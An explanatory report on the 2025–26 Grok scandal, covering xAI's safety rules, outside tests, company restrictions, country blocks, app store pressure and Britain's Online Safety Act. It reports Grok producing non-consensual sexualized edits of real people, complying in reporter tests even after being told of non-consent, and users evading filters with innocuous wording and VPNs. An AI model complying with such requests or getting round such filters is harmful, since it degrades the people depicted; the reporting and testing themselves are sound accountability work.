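xAI publishes Grok's safety instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Belanger found in early January that the company had last updated them two months earlier. They gave "the highest priority" to a rule against helping anyone who clearly intends to create CSAM. But they also told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes was subject to "no restrictions".

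Georges called the instruction to assume good intent "silly", since a user can hide a bad intention and a chatbot can't reliably detect it. The criticism is fair, but it's less clear how much Grok's written instructions contributed to the surge. Georges had never worked with xAI and was guessing at how its checks fit together. The passage about fictional adults also does not permit undressing real women in images.

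xAI's acceptable use policy did address real people. It prohibited sexualizing children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". A bikini picture is usually not pornographic, so a user could humiliate a woman with one and arguably stay within the policy. This matches Grok's behavior since the spring of 2025. On X, then, much of the surge was probably not a failure of the safeguards at all, because xAI had not told them to block near-nudity.

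The rules were also hard to enforce. Musk said in January that Grok's settings for adult content allowed "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States, as in an R-rated film. Enforcing that rule requires distinguishing imaginary people from real ones and adults from teenagers, while a ban on all nudity requires only detecting nudity. Age is especially hard to judge from a picture. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't draw a hard line ends up with "more gray areas".

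Grok's public account was also the least restricted version in some respects. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that the account's content rules were weaker than the Grok app's and tolerated more abuse and stereotypes. The website did not check users' ages.

### The safety team

Siddiqui and colleagues reported in the Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Many later accounts repeat the number. Vergnolle compares it with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users and attributes the staffing figure to internal documents, although the Post attributed it to two of its sources.

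A larger team would not necessarily have prevented the surge in sexualized images. The Post described this team's job as preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior had other responsibilities for preventing widespread harm, and X had its own safety teams.

According to the report, three of those senior employees announced in early December that they were leaving, only weeks before xAI added the "Edit Image" button, and X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns. This second problem mattered because X could remove a picture once it was online, but only xAI could change the model that made it.

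xAI had also skipped a common form of outside scrutiny. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its newest language model, without a system card, the report in which AI companies usually describe a model's risks and safety tests, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A system card for a language model might have said nothing about photo editing, but the omission fits a pattern of releasing products first.

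### Internal warnings

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Neither Musk nor the companies answered the newspaper's detailed questions. Their article does not say which managers received the warnings or what those managers replied.

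A worker on the image generator told the same reporters that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. That figure is one person's recollection, and the requests that reached reviewers may not have been typical. It is also far above the roughly 25 percent in Reuters' incomplete count of January 2. Even if the rate was much lower, people inside xAI would still have seen Grok undressing strangers more than six months before the surge. The public could see it too, since a post on X about the practice got more than 27 million views in June.

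xAI had therefore identified the danger in its own assessment and had examples of it in its data. But according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, it rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards, and did not consider that a large number of users might do it at once.

### The companies' explanation: lapses and misuse

X Corp. and xAI told the commissioner that, after the editing button appeared, "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards by using harmless-sounding words for what they wanted. Musk similarly spoke of "adversarial hacking" of prompts and said that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. Users got apologies from Grok, but an xAI employee had also responded. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Parsa Tajik replied to a complaint on X by saying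 that the team was looking into "further tightening" the safeguards.

Part of this explanation is credible. Filters existed, some users looked for ways around them, and word filters are easy to evade. The images of children also plainly violated xAI's rules.

Workarounds are a weak explanation for the whole surge. Many people asked openly for bikinis, often in the repeated wording that the Centre for Information Resilience found. Even if a phrase starts as a workaround, a company can block it once thousands of people are posting it in public. xAI did not do so quickly. X's first official statement, a warning to users on January 3, announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The first technical restrictions came on January 8, eleven days after the companies say they began investigating.

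In the second half of January, after xAI had announced new restrictions, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They did not disguise their requests, and they told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters report, says that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, or about three-quarters overall. In 17 of the first 45, the reporters had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times.

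### How other companies' tools compare

Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. It was therefore technically possible in January 2026 to recognize such requests. But the test was easy because the reporters stated that there was no consent. It doesn't show how the rivals would have treated a user who simply asked for different clothes. Reuters also didn't ask any of the chatbots, including Grok, for full nudity.

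Later tests found that safeguards varied among other chatbots. WIRED gave them requests that users had successfully used on Grok to make demeaning images of famous women. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the requests, but Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Safeguards also varied in text conversations. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots, not including Grok, against the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. For one request, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation, Gemini supplied the harmful content, and ChatGPT fell in between. About a third of all attacks in the audit succeeded.

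xAI's rivals also have imperfect safeguards, as the 35 US state attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January acknowledged. But they thought Grok "merits special attention" because it made such images so easy to produce and spread, according to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that no other image-editing service works like Grok.

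### The critics' explanation: a commercial choice

The attorneys general also wrote that the ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. Virginia made the same allegation in its November 2026 lawsuit. It alleged that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards to bring Grok to tens of millions of new users, and marketed a "spicy mode" that was "built to produce nudity", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Vergnolle writes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

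There is good evidence that xAI saw sexual content as a way to attract users. In the spring of 2025 it asked employees who trained Grok to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would work with sexual material. Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Soon afterward xAI released Ani, an animated companion whose instructions described her as "always a little horny". Siddiqui and colleagues saw a copy of the waiver and verified the instructions, so this part of their report doesn't depend only on what anonymous sources remembered.

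None of this proves that xAI wanted users to digitally undress strangers. It offered its companions and Spicy setting to adults who wanted sexual content, and a company can do that while blocking edits of real people. X and xAI both told the Canadian commissioner that they never intended to generate sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, and no published document contradicts them. Sexualized images of children put xAI in legal danger and brought it no obvious benefit.

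The evidence better supports a weaker version of the critics' case. Even if nobody at xAI decided to offer nudification, the company made three commercial decisions. It chose to permit sexual content, which made filtering harder. It put the editing tool into public threads without assessing what would happen there. It then kept the tool running while the results were visible to everyone, including Musk, who joked about them.

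Grok gained users from the scandal. Its average daily app downloads worldwide were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December, according to Sensor Tower, a market research firm cited in the Post's report. Some of the new users may have seen Grok in the news and wanted to try it for other reasons. The growth came too late to explain why the safeguards were weak in December, but it may help explain why xAI was slow to strengthen them in January.

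## What did X and xAI change, and did the changes work?

X and xAI tightened the restrictions on Grok in several steps between January and October 2026. Within days of the first step, sexualized pictures became much rarer in Grok's public replies on X. The changes had much less effect elsewhere. At the end of January, reporters could still get Grok to undress people in photographs, and in June Grok's website still hosted sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

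### Paywalls, country blocks and content filters

A paywall limits who can use a tool, a country block limits where people can use it, and a content filter limits what it will make. The difference is easiest to see in a rough formula:

abusive pictures = people with access × abusive requests per person × share of requests that succeed

A paywall reduces the number of people with access. Many casual users won't pay to humiliate someone, and those who do pay leave billing details. But every subscriber gets the same tool as before, and the company earns money from the abusive ones too. A country block also limits access, based on where each user seems to be. A content filter lowers the share of requests that succeed. Of these remedies, only the filter protects a woman from a subscriber who lives in a country without a block.

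### January 9: image replies for subscribers only

On January 8, Grok's account on X began making pictures only for paying subscribers, although most reports date this first restriction to January 9. Anyone else who tagged the account and asked for a picture got a message that image features were for subscribers, with a link to sign up.

The limit was narrower than the message suggested. People without a subscription could still use the "Edit Image" button on X, Grok's app, and its website, which made more graphic pictures. Subscribers could go on as before. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) pointed out that users could still digitally undress women, and Futurism (2026) added that they could do so "as long as they pay up".

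In the last week of December, about half of the images that AI Forensics sampled from Grok's public feed showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share had fallen below 10 percent.

The paywall alone probably does not explain this drop. It should have reduced the number of pictures, but it would have lowered the share showing people in bikinis or underwear only if subscribers asked for them much less often than other users did. More likely, X or xAI had begun to filter requests or finished pictures before announcing it. AI Forensics also read the drop as a sign of new safeguards. At the early January rate of about 20,000 images an hour, 10 percent would still be 2,000 an hour, though the paywall must have reduced the total.

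### January 14: a ban on undressing real people

On January 14, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X's safety team posted a longer list of changes. Its main promise, according to The Washington Times (2026), was that the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in bikinis or similarly revealing outfits, even for subscribers.

X also kept the paywall on the Grok account as an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). It announced further restrictions in jurisdictions "where such content is illegal". The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* notes that X did not name the jurisdictions.

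The announcement combined a content filter, a paywall and a country block. The filter mattered most, but X promised it only for the Grok account, which replies in public threads. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) quotes a slightly different version of the promise, with the words "on X globally" after "account". X may have reworded the post to clarify its scope. Neither version mentions Grok's website or app.

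The quoted promise in the announcement concerned what the Grok account did with pictures of real people. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) presented the announcement as an attempt to restrict "Spicy Mode", but that setting belonged to Grok Imagine.

Officials generally approved of the changes. Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully. On January 15, The Washington Times cited multiple reports that X had not yet stopped the edits.

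### Musk's "literally zero"

Earlier on January 14, Musk had written that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added, "Literally zero."

By then, more than two weeks had passed since Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls. On January 2, Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, some of which were later removed. Three days later, a European Commission spokesman said some of Grok's explicit output involved "child-like images" and called it illegal, according to Fortune. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026), published the day Ofcom opened its investigation, reported that the Internet Watch Foundation had also said Grok produced sexualized images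 of children.

Musk's statement addressed only naked images of children and only what he was aware of. Pictures of children in swimwear or underwear do not contradict it, and outsiders cannot establish what he knew. WIRED's January 7 report on Grok Imagine creations showing very young-looking people in sexual activity is harder to reconcile with it. Grok may have invented those people, and their ages were estimates. Still, the report had been public for a week when Musk spoke, so his statement is poor evidence of what Grok had made.

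### What reporters could still make in late January

In the largest test after the ban, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualize photographs of themselves and one another. Grok complied with 82 percent of the 55 requests they made between January 14 and 16, when X may still have been putting the ban into effect. The second round, on January 27 and 28, is therefore better evidence of whether the ban worked. Grok complied with 29 of those 43 requests, or 67 percent.

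Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected changes to Grok or mere randomness. One way to check is to compare the gap of 14 percentage points with its standard error, which measures how much such a gap tends to vary by chance. With an overall success rate of 75.5 percent, the standard error is

√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 points. The gap is 1.6 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least that size roughly one time in ten. This assumes that the attempts were independent, which is doubtful because the same few people made them all. Grok may have become somewhat stricter, but it still complied with most requests two weeks after the ban.

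In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters' invented scenarios described the person in the picture as particularly vulnerable. One reporter in London described a male colleague as shy and said that he would not want to see himself in a bikini. Grok made the picture, made more after the reporter claimed that the man had been abused as a child, and continued after the reporter said that he had seen the pictures and was crying. Such warnings did not reliably stop Grok, but the count of 31 covers only successful attempts, so it does not show whether they made Grok any less likely to comply.

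CBS News ran a smaller test on January 26, using a picture of one reporter who had agreed to it. Grok put the reporter in a transparent bikini both in its free standalone app and through the tool for verified users on X. It did so when the journalists used a device in Britain and when they used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be elsewhere, to simulate users in Belgium and the United States.

The British result also casts doubt on the country restrictions. Sharing non-consensual intimate images is illegal in Britain, so Britain would presumably count as a place "where such content is illegal". Either X did not think British law covered these pictures, or the restriction did not work on the routes that CBS News tried.

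When asked about consent, Grok replied that it did not know who the person was and therefore treated the request as "fictional/fun image editing". Like Grok's apologies, this answer is weak evidence of what xAI had decided. But if xAI did tell Grok to treat people it doesn't recognize as fictional, that rule would protect celebrities but almost no one else, because a model cannot recognize most people.

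These results are compatible with the improvement that AI Forensics measured. According to The Independent, Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images in such large numbers by the time of the Reuters tests. The ban seems to have reduced these images in public replies, which reduced public humiliation under victims' own posts. But people could still get the same kind of picture by using Grok privately, then save it from the app and share it elsewhere.

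The filters may also have treated women and men differently. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new measures blocked some of the more obvious requests but that creative wording could get around them. Since six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, the overall success rate could overstate how often Grok still undressed women. However, one reporter still got a bikini picture of a woman after telling Grok she was a friend's sister who had not been asked.

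### Why a country block leaves victims exposed

A country block depends on where the user is, so it does not protect people in that country from users elsewhere. Even if Grok refuses to undress anyone for users in Britain, a man in a country without a block can still upload a British woman's photograph and publish the result. If X hides that picture from users in Britain, people abroad can still see it. The woman herself may not, which makes it harder for her to report it or find out who made it.

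The block does not reliably stop people near her. A former partner in the same town can use a VPN to appear to be abroad, as the CBS News journalists in Britain did when they appeared to be in Belgium.

Blocking only what is illegal in each place leaves another gap, because laws differ on how much a picture must show to be illegal. The US Take It Down Act, a federal law against non-consensual intimate imagery, may cover full nudity and explicit sex acts, according to The Independent, but the Reuters reporters asked for neither. A humiliating bikini picture may therefore remain available to users in much of the world.

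Companies use country blocks partly because national laws encourage them. Ofcom emphasizes that the Online Safety Act protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. This limit makes sense because a national regulator has no mandate over what people see abroad. But a woman shown in one of these images is harmed wherever people see it, and only a filter that applies in every country addresses that harm directly.

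### March: Grok Imagine for subscribers only

By March 19, xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on both the website and the app. This closed the most obvious gap in the January paywall, which had let users who couldn't generate a picture through Grok's account on X without paying get the same picture for free on Grok's website.

The new limit did not change what subscribers could make, and it did not affect pictures xAI already hosted. In June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic. They showed celebrities and an elected American official. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK.

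WIRED reported on pictures xAI hosted, whereas Reuters and CBS News tested what Grok would make. Some of the pictures may have dated from before the January ban, and a filter on new requests would not have deleted them. But Clubic also reports that people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions, so old pictures were probably not the whole problem.

Famous women should be among the easiest victims for xAI to protect, because software can recognize many of them. The company could have searched the pictures on its own website for well-known faces. Journalists found dozens of them five months after the surge, which suggests that xAI had not searched, or not thoroughly. Private individuals are worse off, since neither software nor a reporter is likely to recognize them.

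By then, the company also had a financial reason to fix the problem. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock-market listing.

### October: a block on pornography in Britain

The newest restriction became public on October 14, when Ofcom published an update on its investigation. X had blocked users with British IP addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content through the Grok app, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. The article notes that users can get around the block with a VPN. X had separately fixed a flaw in its age checks for pornography.

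This restriction combines a country block with a content filter. It covers the app, which January's worldwide promise did not mention, and it applies to viewing and sharing images as well as making them. But it covers only pornography, and most pictures from the surge were not pornographic. It also doesn't stop a user outside Britain from making pornography of a British woman.

### Where the restrictions stand in December 2026

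No outside test from autumn 2026 appears to have been published, so it is unknown how well the filters work now. Some recent coverage can make older findings look current. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters' finding that Grok was still making sexualized images after users said that the people had not consented, which matches the January tests. X's long statement after the November lawsuits, which Harrison Dupré describes as much more serious in tone, does not replace a new test of the filters.

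The table lists the restrictions on each route and the latest outside findings about it.

| Route to Grok | Main restrictions announced | Latest outside finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Subscribers only; no editing of real people into revealing clothing | Minimal attire in under 10% of images, January 13–14 | AI Forensics |
| Tool for verified users on X | Restrictions where such content is illegal, in unspecified places | Undressed a consenting reporter, January 26 | CBS News |
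| Grok's website and app | Grok Imagine for subscribers only; pornography blocked in the app for British IP addresses | Dozens of deepfakes still on the website, June | Clubic |

More recent evidence may come from Britain. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would conduct a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). They planned to do this in February and March, before most of the later restrictions. Ofcom's official page on the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), contained no results from the audit as of its last update in October, but Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

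## What did blocking Grok, or threatening to, achieve?

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, for between five days and about three weeks. Each lifted its block after X or xAI promised stronger safeguards. The blocks may have added to the pressure behind the worldwide restrictions of January 14, but xAI had begun to restrict Grok before the first block. The blocks also did little to block Grok's public account on X. Apple's private threat to remove the Grok app from its store seems to have affected the app more directly.

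### Indonesia

Indonesia's communications ministry, Komdigi, blocked Grok on January 10 and summoned X to explain itself. It relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation. Article 9 requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Because the rule covers facilitating, X could not escape it just by blaming the users who made the requests. In its initial findings, the ministry said Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornographic content from real photographs of Indonesian residents, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

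The ministry began restoring access on February 1, after X Corp. sent the minister a letter listing stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online services, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. He threatened to block Grok again if X broke its promises. He also said the ministry would verify the measures and keep testing them, as VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* reported. The ministry does not appear to have published any results.

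### Malaysia

Malaysia followed with its own block on January 11. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) had sent X Corp. and xAI notices on January 3 and 8, citing Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene and grossly offensive online content. X Corp. replied on January 7 and 9. *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026) reports that the commission found both replies relied mainly on users reporting bad content and did not address the risks in the tool's design.

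The commission had a good point. A woman can report a picture only after Grok has made it, and only if she finds it.

By January 22 the commission had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok, including one it had filed itself. That is a small number for a nationwide block, but complaints are a poor measure of this abuse because victims may never discover it.

The commission also announced that it would sue, saying that "liability cannot be disclaimed where systemic safeguards have failed" (The Star, *MCMC to sue X over Grok misuse*, 2026). It is unclear whether the commission ever filed the suit. When the block ended, Ganesan (2026), in *MCMC Lifts Ban On Grok After Applying New Safety Measures*, reported only that the commission had considered legal action.

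On January 21 the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met representatives of X, who told him the necessary measures were in place. The next day he assured Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make "sexually explicit or obscene images and videos", according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). The commission lifted the block on January 23 and promised to keep monitoring Grok. It cited X's confirmation, not a test of its own, as the reason for its decision, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

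Four days later, Reuters reporters began the second round of their tests, in which Grok still complied with most requests. The results are a reason to doubt any untested assurance, but they do not prove that X misled Malaysia. Grok might have behaved differently there, and the reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the resulting pictures may not have met the minister's description.

### The Philippines

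The Philippines announced its block on January 15, hours after X had promised to stop Grok from undressing real people. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," said Renato Paraiso of the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, according to The Standard's *Philippines to ban Grok over deepfakes*. Internet providers cut off the site on January 16. Officials cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*, the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009.

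The government changed its position quickly. By January 19 the technology department was saying xAI had dealt with the immediate misuse, and on January 21 it lifted the block. Paraiso said xAI had promised Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation". Taken literally, that would rule out all photo editing, but Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety* (2026) describes a narrower pledge to disable editing features that could be used for deepfakes and to exclude pornography entirely.

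In the Philippines, Paraiso said, "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place ..." But Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the department reached its conclusion "based on information provided by xAI", and describes no tests of Grok.

Both sides also had reasons to settle. The technology secretary, Henry Aguda, told xAI that if it protected the Philippines, he would unblock Grok and the company could "use us as reference in other countries", according to Marketing-Interactive's *Philippines signals possible lifting of Grok ban after xAI pledges safeguards*. xAI would get a government's endorsement while other governments were still investigating it, and the Philippines could say that its block had worked.

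### What the blocks missed

All three governments acted through internet providers, which can stop customers from reaching a particular web address. Grok's own site has a separate address, so providers could block it without affecting anything else. The version inside X is part of the social network, so blocking it the same way would have meant blocking all of X.

Paraiso acknowledged on the first day that people could still use Grok on X. He told Bloomberg "that's the challenge for us", because the government could block only websites (Venzon, 2026, *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok, eyes X talks*). BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) also found that Grok was still available on X, although some people using the mobile app got a connection error. The error may have come from parts of X that depended on Grok's own site. The Canadian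 privacy commissioner said the "Edit Image" button depended on that site during the surge, so the block may have disabled the button for some users.

The evidence from Malaysia is weaker. TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) reported that Grok still worked in X's app and on its website, but the tester was using a VPN, which could have bypassed the block.

The blocks cut most people off from Grok's website and app but not from its public account on X, which by then generated images only for subscribers.

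### India and Japan: demands without a block

India threatened X's legal protection instead of its access to users. In a January 2 notice, the IT ministry demanded a full review of Grok and gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Grok access restored in the Philippines after developer assures changes*, which cites Bloomberg. If X did not comply, it risked losing its safe harbor, the rule that protects a platform from liability for what its users post. That is potentially a more serious threat than a block of a few days.

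It is less clear what X reported to the ministry. The 72 hours ended around January 5, and the first technical restriction on Grok came on January 8. The restriction could have been a response to India, but France and Malaysia had also complained by then. Because it applied worldwide, its scope does not show which country, if any, prompted it.

Japan had much less power. On January 9 its Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. It said it might issue non-binding "administrative guidance" under the country's AI Promotion Act, which sets no penalties for ignoring such guidance. A week later the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said that X had still not replied. By then, X had promised much of what Japan wanted by announcing its worldwide ban on undressing real people.

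### The app stores

On January 9, Democratic US senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with its violations of the stores' rules, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). The senators said both stores prohibit disturbing and offensive content, including sexual images of women and children made without consent.

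The senators also used the companies' own business arguments against them. Apple and Google defend their control over app distribution partly by saying that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. In their letter, quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan urge Apple and Google to remove X* from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators wrote that ignoring X's conduct would undermine that claim "in public and in court".

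On January 15, a campaign called Get Grok Gone made the same demand in letters to both companies. It argued that xAI's new restrictions were inadequate and accused the stores of profiting from abusive images. App stores usually take a share of subscriptions sold through apps, so xAI's paywall on image tools made that accusation harder to dismiss.

Neither company removed the apps, and for three months neither appeared to have done anything. In April, NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines and told the developers to plan better moderation. It rejected a first update to Grok because the changes did not go far enough. After the next round, Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, according to a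 passage from the letter reproduced in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple approved a later version after further changes. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store over deepfake* reports only one rejection, but the passage from Apple's letter better fits two.

Apple could also require changes that a government with only a website block could not. It could reject a version of the app, explain what was wrong and wait for a new one. Removing the app would have affected new downloads on iPhones in every country. But Apple had no such control over Grok's website, where WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women in June.

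The version Apple approved may not have solved the problem in the app either. CBS News got the standalone app to digitally undress a consenting reporter on January 26. Reports on Apple's letter don't give the date of the final approval, so the test could have come before or after it.

Google's response is unknown. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that neither company had published its answer to the senators, and no similar letter from Google has become public.

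### Did the blocks cause the changes?

xAI limited public image replies to subscribers on January 8, two days before Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, so no block caused that first restriction. *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026) also places this limit before the block. The Philippines blocked Grok after the worldwide ban on undressing real people, so its block can't have caused the ban.

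The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could have contributed to X's ban of January 14, four days after the first block. But by then the British prime minister had also talked about banning X, Ofcom had opened its investigation, and the senators had written to the app stores. California announced its investigation on the same day as the ban, and Apple made its private threat at some point in January. Without internal documents, nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these mattered. Even without the blocks, X would probably have announced something similar, since Britain and California alone gave it strong reasons to.

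There is a better case that the blocks got X and xAI to engage with the governments. X's January replies to Malaysia had mainly described its reporting tools. After Malaysia blocked Grok, X's representatives met the minister and said that they had put preventive measures in place. X Corp. also put its promises to Indonesia in writing, and xAI offered to adapt Grok for the Philippines. Musk had said that Grok would "obey the laws of any given country", so changes for individual countries are plausible, but no independent test seems to have established whether they happened in any of the three.

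### Blocking and lawful speech

Musk called efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. *PH's AI ban* (2026), a column in Manila Standard, similarly called the Philippine block "bureaucratic overreach" that neglected the constitution. Grok is a general chatbot, and most of what people do with it is legal. Blocking the whole site to stop one kind of photo editing also prevents people from using it to look things up, write or translate.

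The governments replied that the blocks were temporary and that X could end them by fixing Grok. The Malaysian commission called its restriction "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings continued, according to The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, also says the authorities presented the restrictions as conditional and corrective. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, added that non-consensual sexual deepfakes violate human rights and dignity, so in her view the people depicted had rights at stake as well as Grok's users.

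Malaysia's block is the easiest to defend as proportionate because the government sent two notices and considered X's answers first. The Philippine government acted just after X had announced the kind of restriction the government wanted, although its distrust of the announcement turned out to be reasonable. A narrower measure, such as switching off image editing in one country, would have restricted much less lawful speech, but only xAI could do that. The blocks are hardest to defend on effectiveness because they cut off lawful uses of Grok's website while Grok's public replies on X, the center of the scandal, stayed online.

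## How far does Britain's Online Safety Act reach?

Britain's Online Safety Act covers the pictures Grok posted on X, but not most of the pictures people made privately on Grok's website or app. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026, and had not published even a provisional decision by early December. Ministers talked about blocking Grok or X, but Britain never did. Unlike the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Ofcom would have to persuade a court before it could block either service.

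### What the Act requires of X

X falls under the Act because its users can see what other users post. It had an estimated 22 million users in Britain, or about 40 percent of adults, according to an Ofcom figure that a British campaign group cited in Good Law Project's *Complaint concerning X Corp* (2025). Ofcom set out to test whether X had met four main duties:

- **Assessing risk:** X must assess how likely people in Britain are to see illegal content on the network, and update the assessment before it makes a significant change.
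- **Reducing risk:** X must take proportionate steps to keep "priority" illegal content away from users. This category includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate images.
- **Removing content:** X must take illegal content down swiftly once it knows about it, and let users report it easily.
- **Protecting children:** X must assess the risks to young users separately and use highly effective age checks to keep them from seeing pornography.

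The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children in July, so all of them applied during the surge.

The duty to update its risk assessment could be difficult for X. The "Edit Image" button let users alter any picture on the network, which looks like a significant change. If X added the button without a new assessment, that could itself be a breach, however people used it. Ofcom has not said publicly what X's assessments contained.

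The other duties apply to X's systems, not individual posts. One illegal picture on X does not prove a breach, because X may have taken reasonable steps and still missed it. Ofcom described itself as "not a censor" when it opened the case, since it does not tell platforms which posts to delete. X must decide whether a picture is illegal.

That decision is hard for many of Grok's pictures. Ofcom said only that the undressed images "may amount to intimate image abuse or pornography", and most pictures from the surge showed people in bikinis or underwear. The case against X will therefore depend partly on how many of the pictures meet the legal definition of an intimate image, and nobody has counted those.

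### Public replies and private images

Suppose a man tags Grok under a colleague's photograph on X, and Grok replies in the thread with a picture of her undressed. Other users can see the picture, so the Act treats it as user content. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) that it makes no difference whether a person or an algorithm created it. If the picture is illegal, X has to deal with it.

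Now suppose he uploads the same photograph to Grok's website, gets the same picture and saves it to his phone. The Act's rules on illegal content generally do not apply, because no other user has seen the picture and Grok did not search the internet to make it. If he later posts it on X, X has to deal with it from then on, but xAI still has no duty under those rules for having made it.

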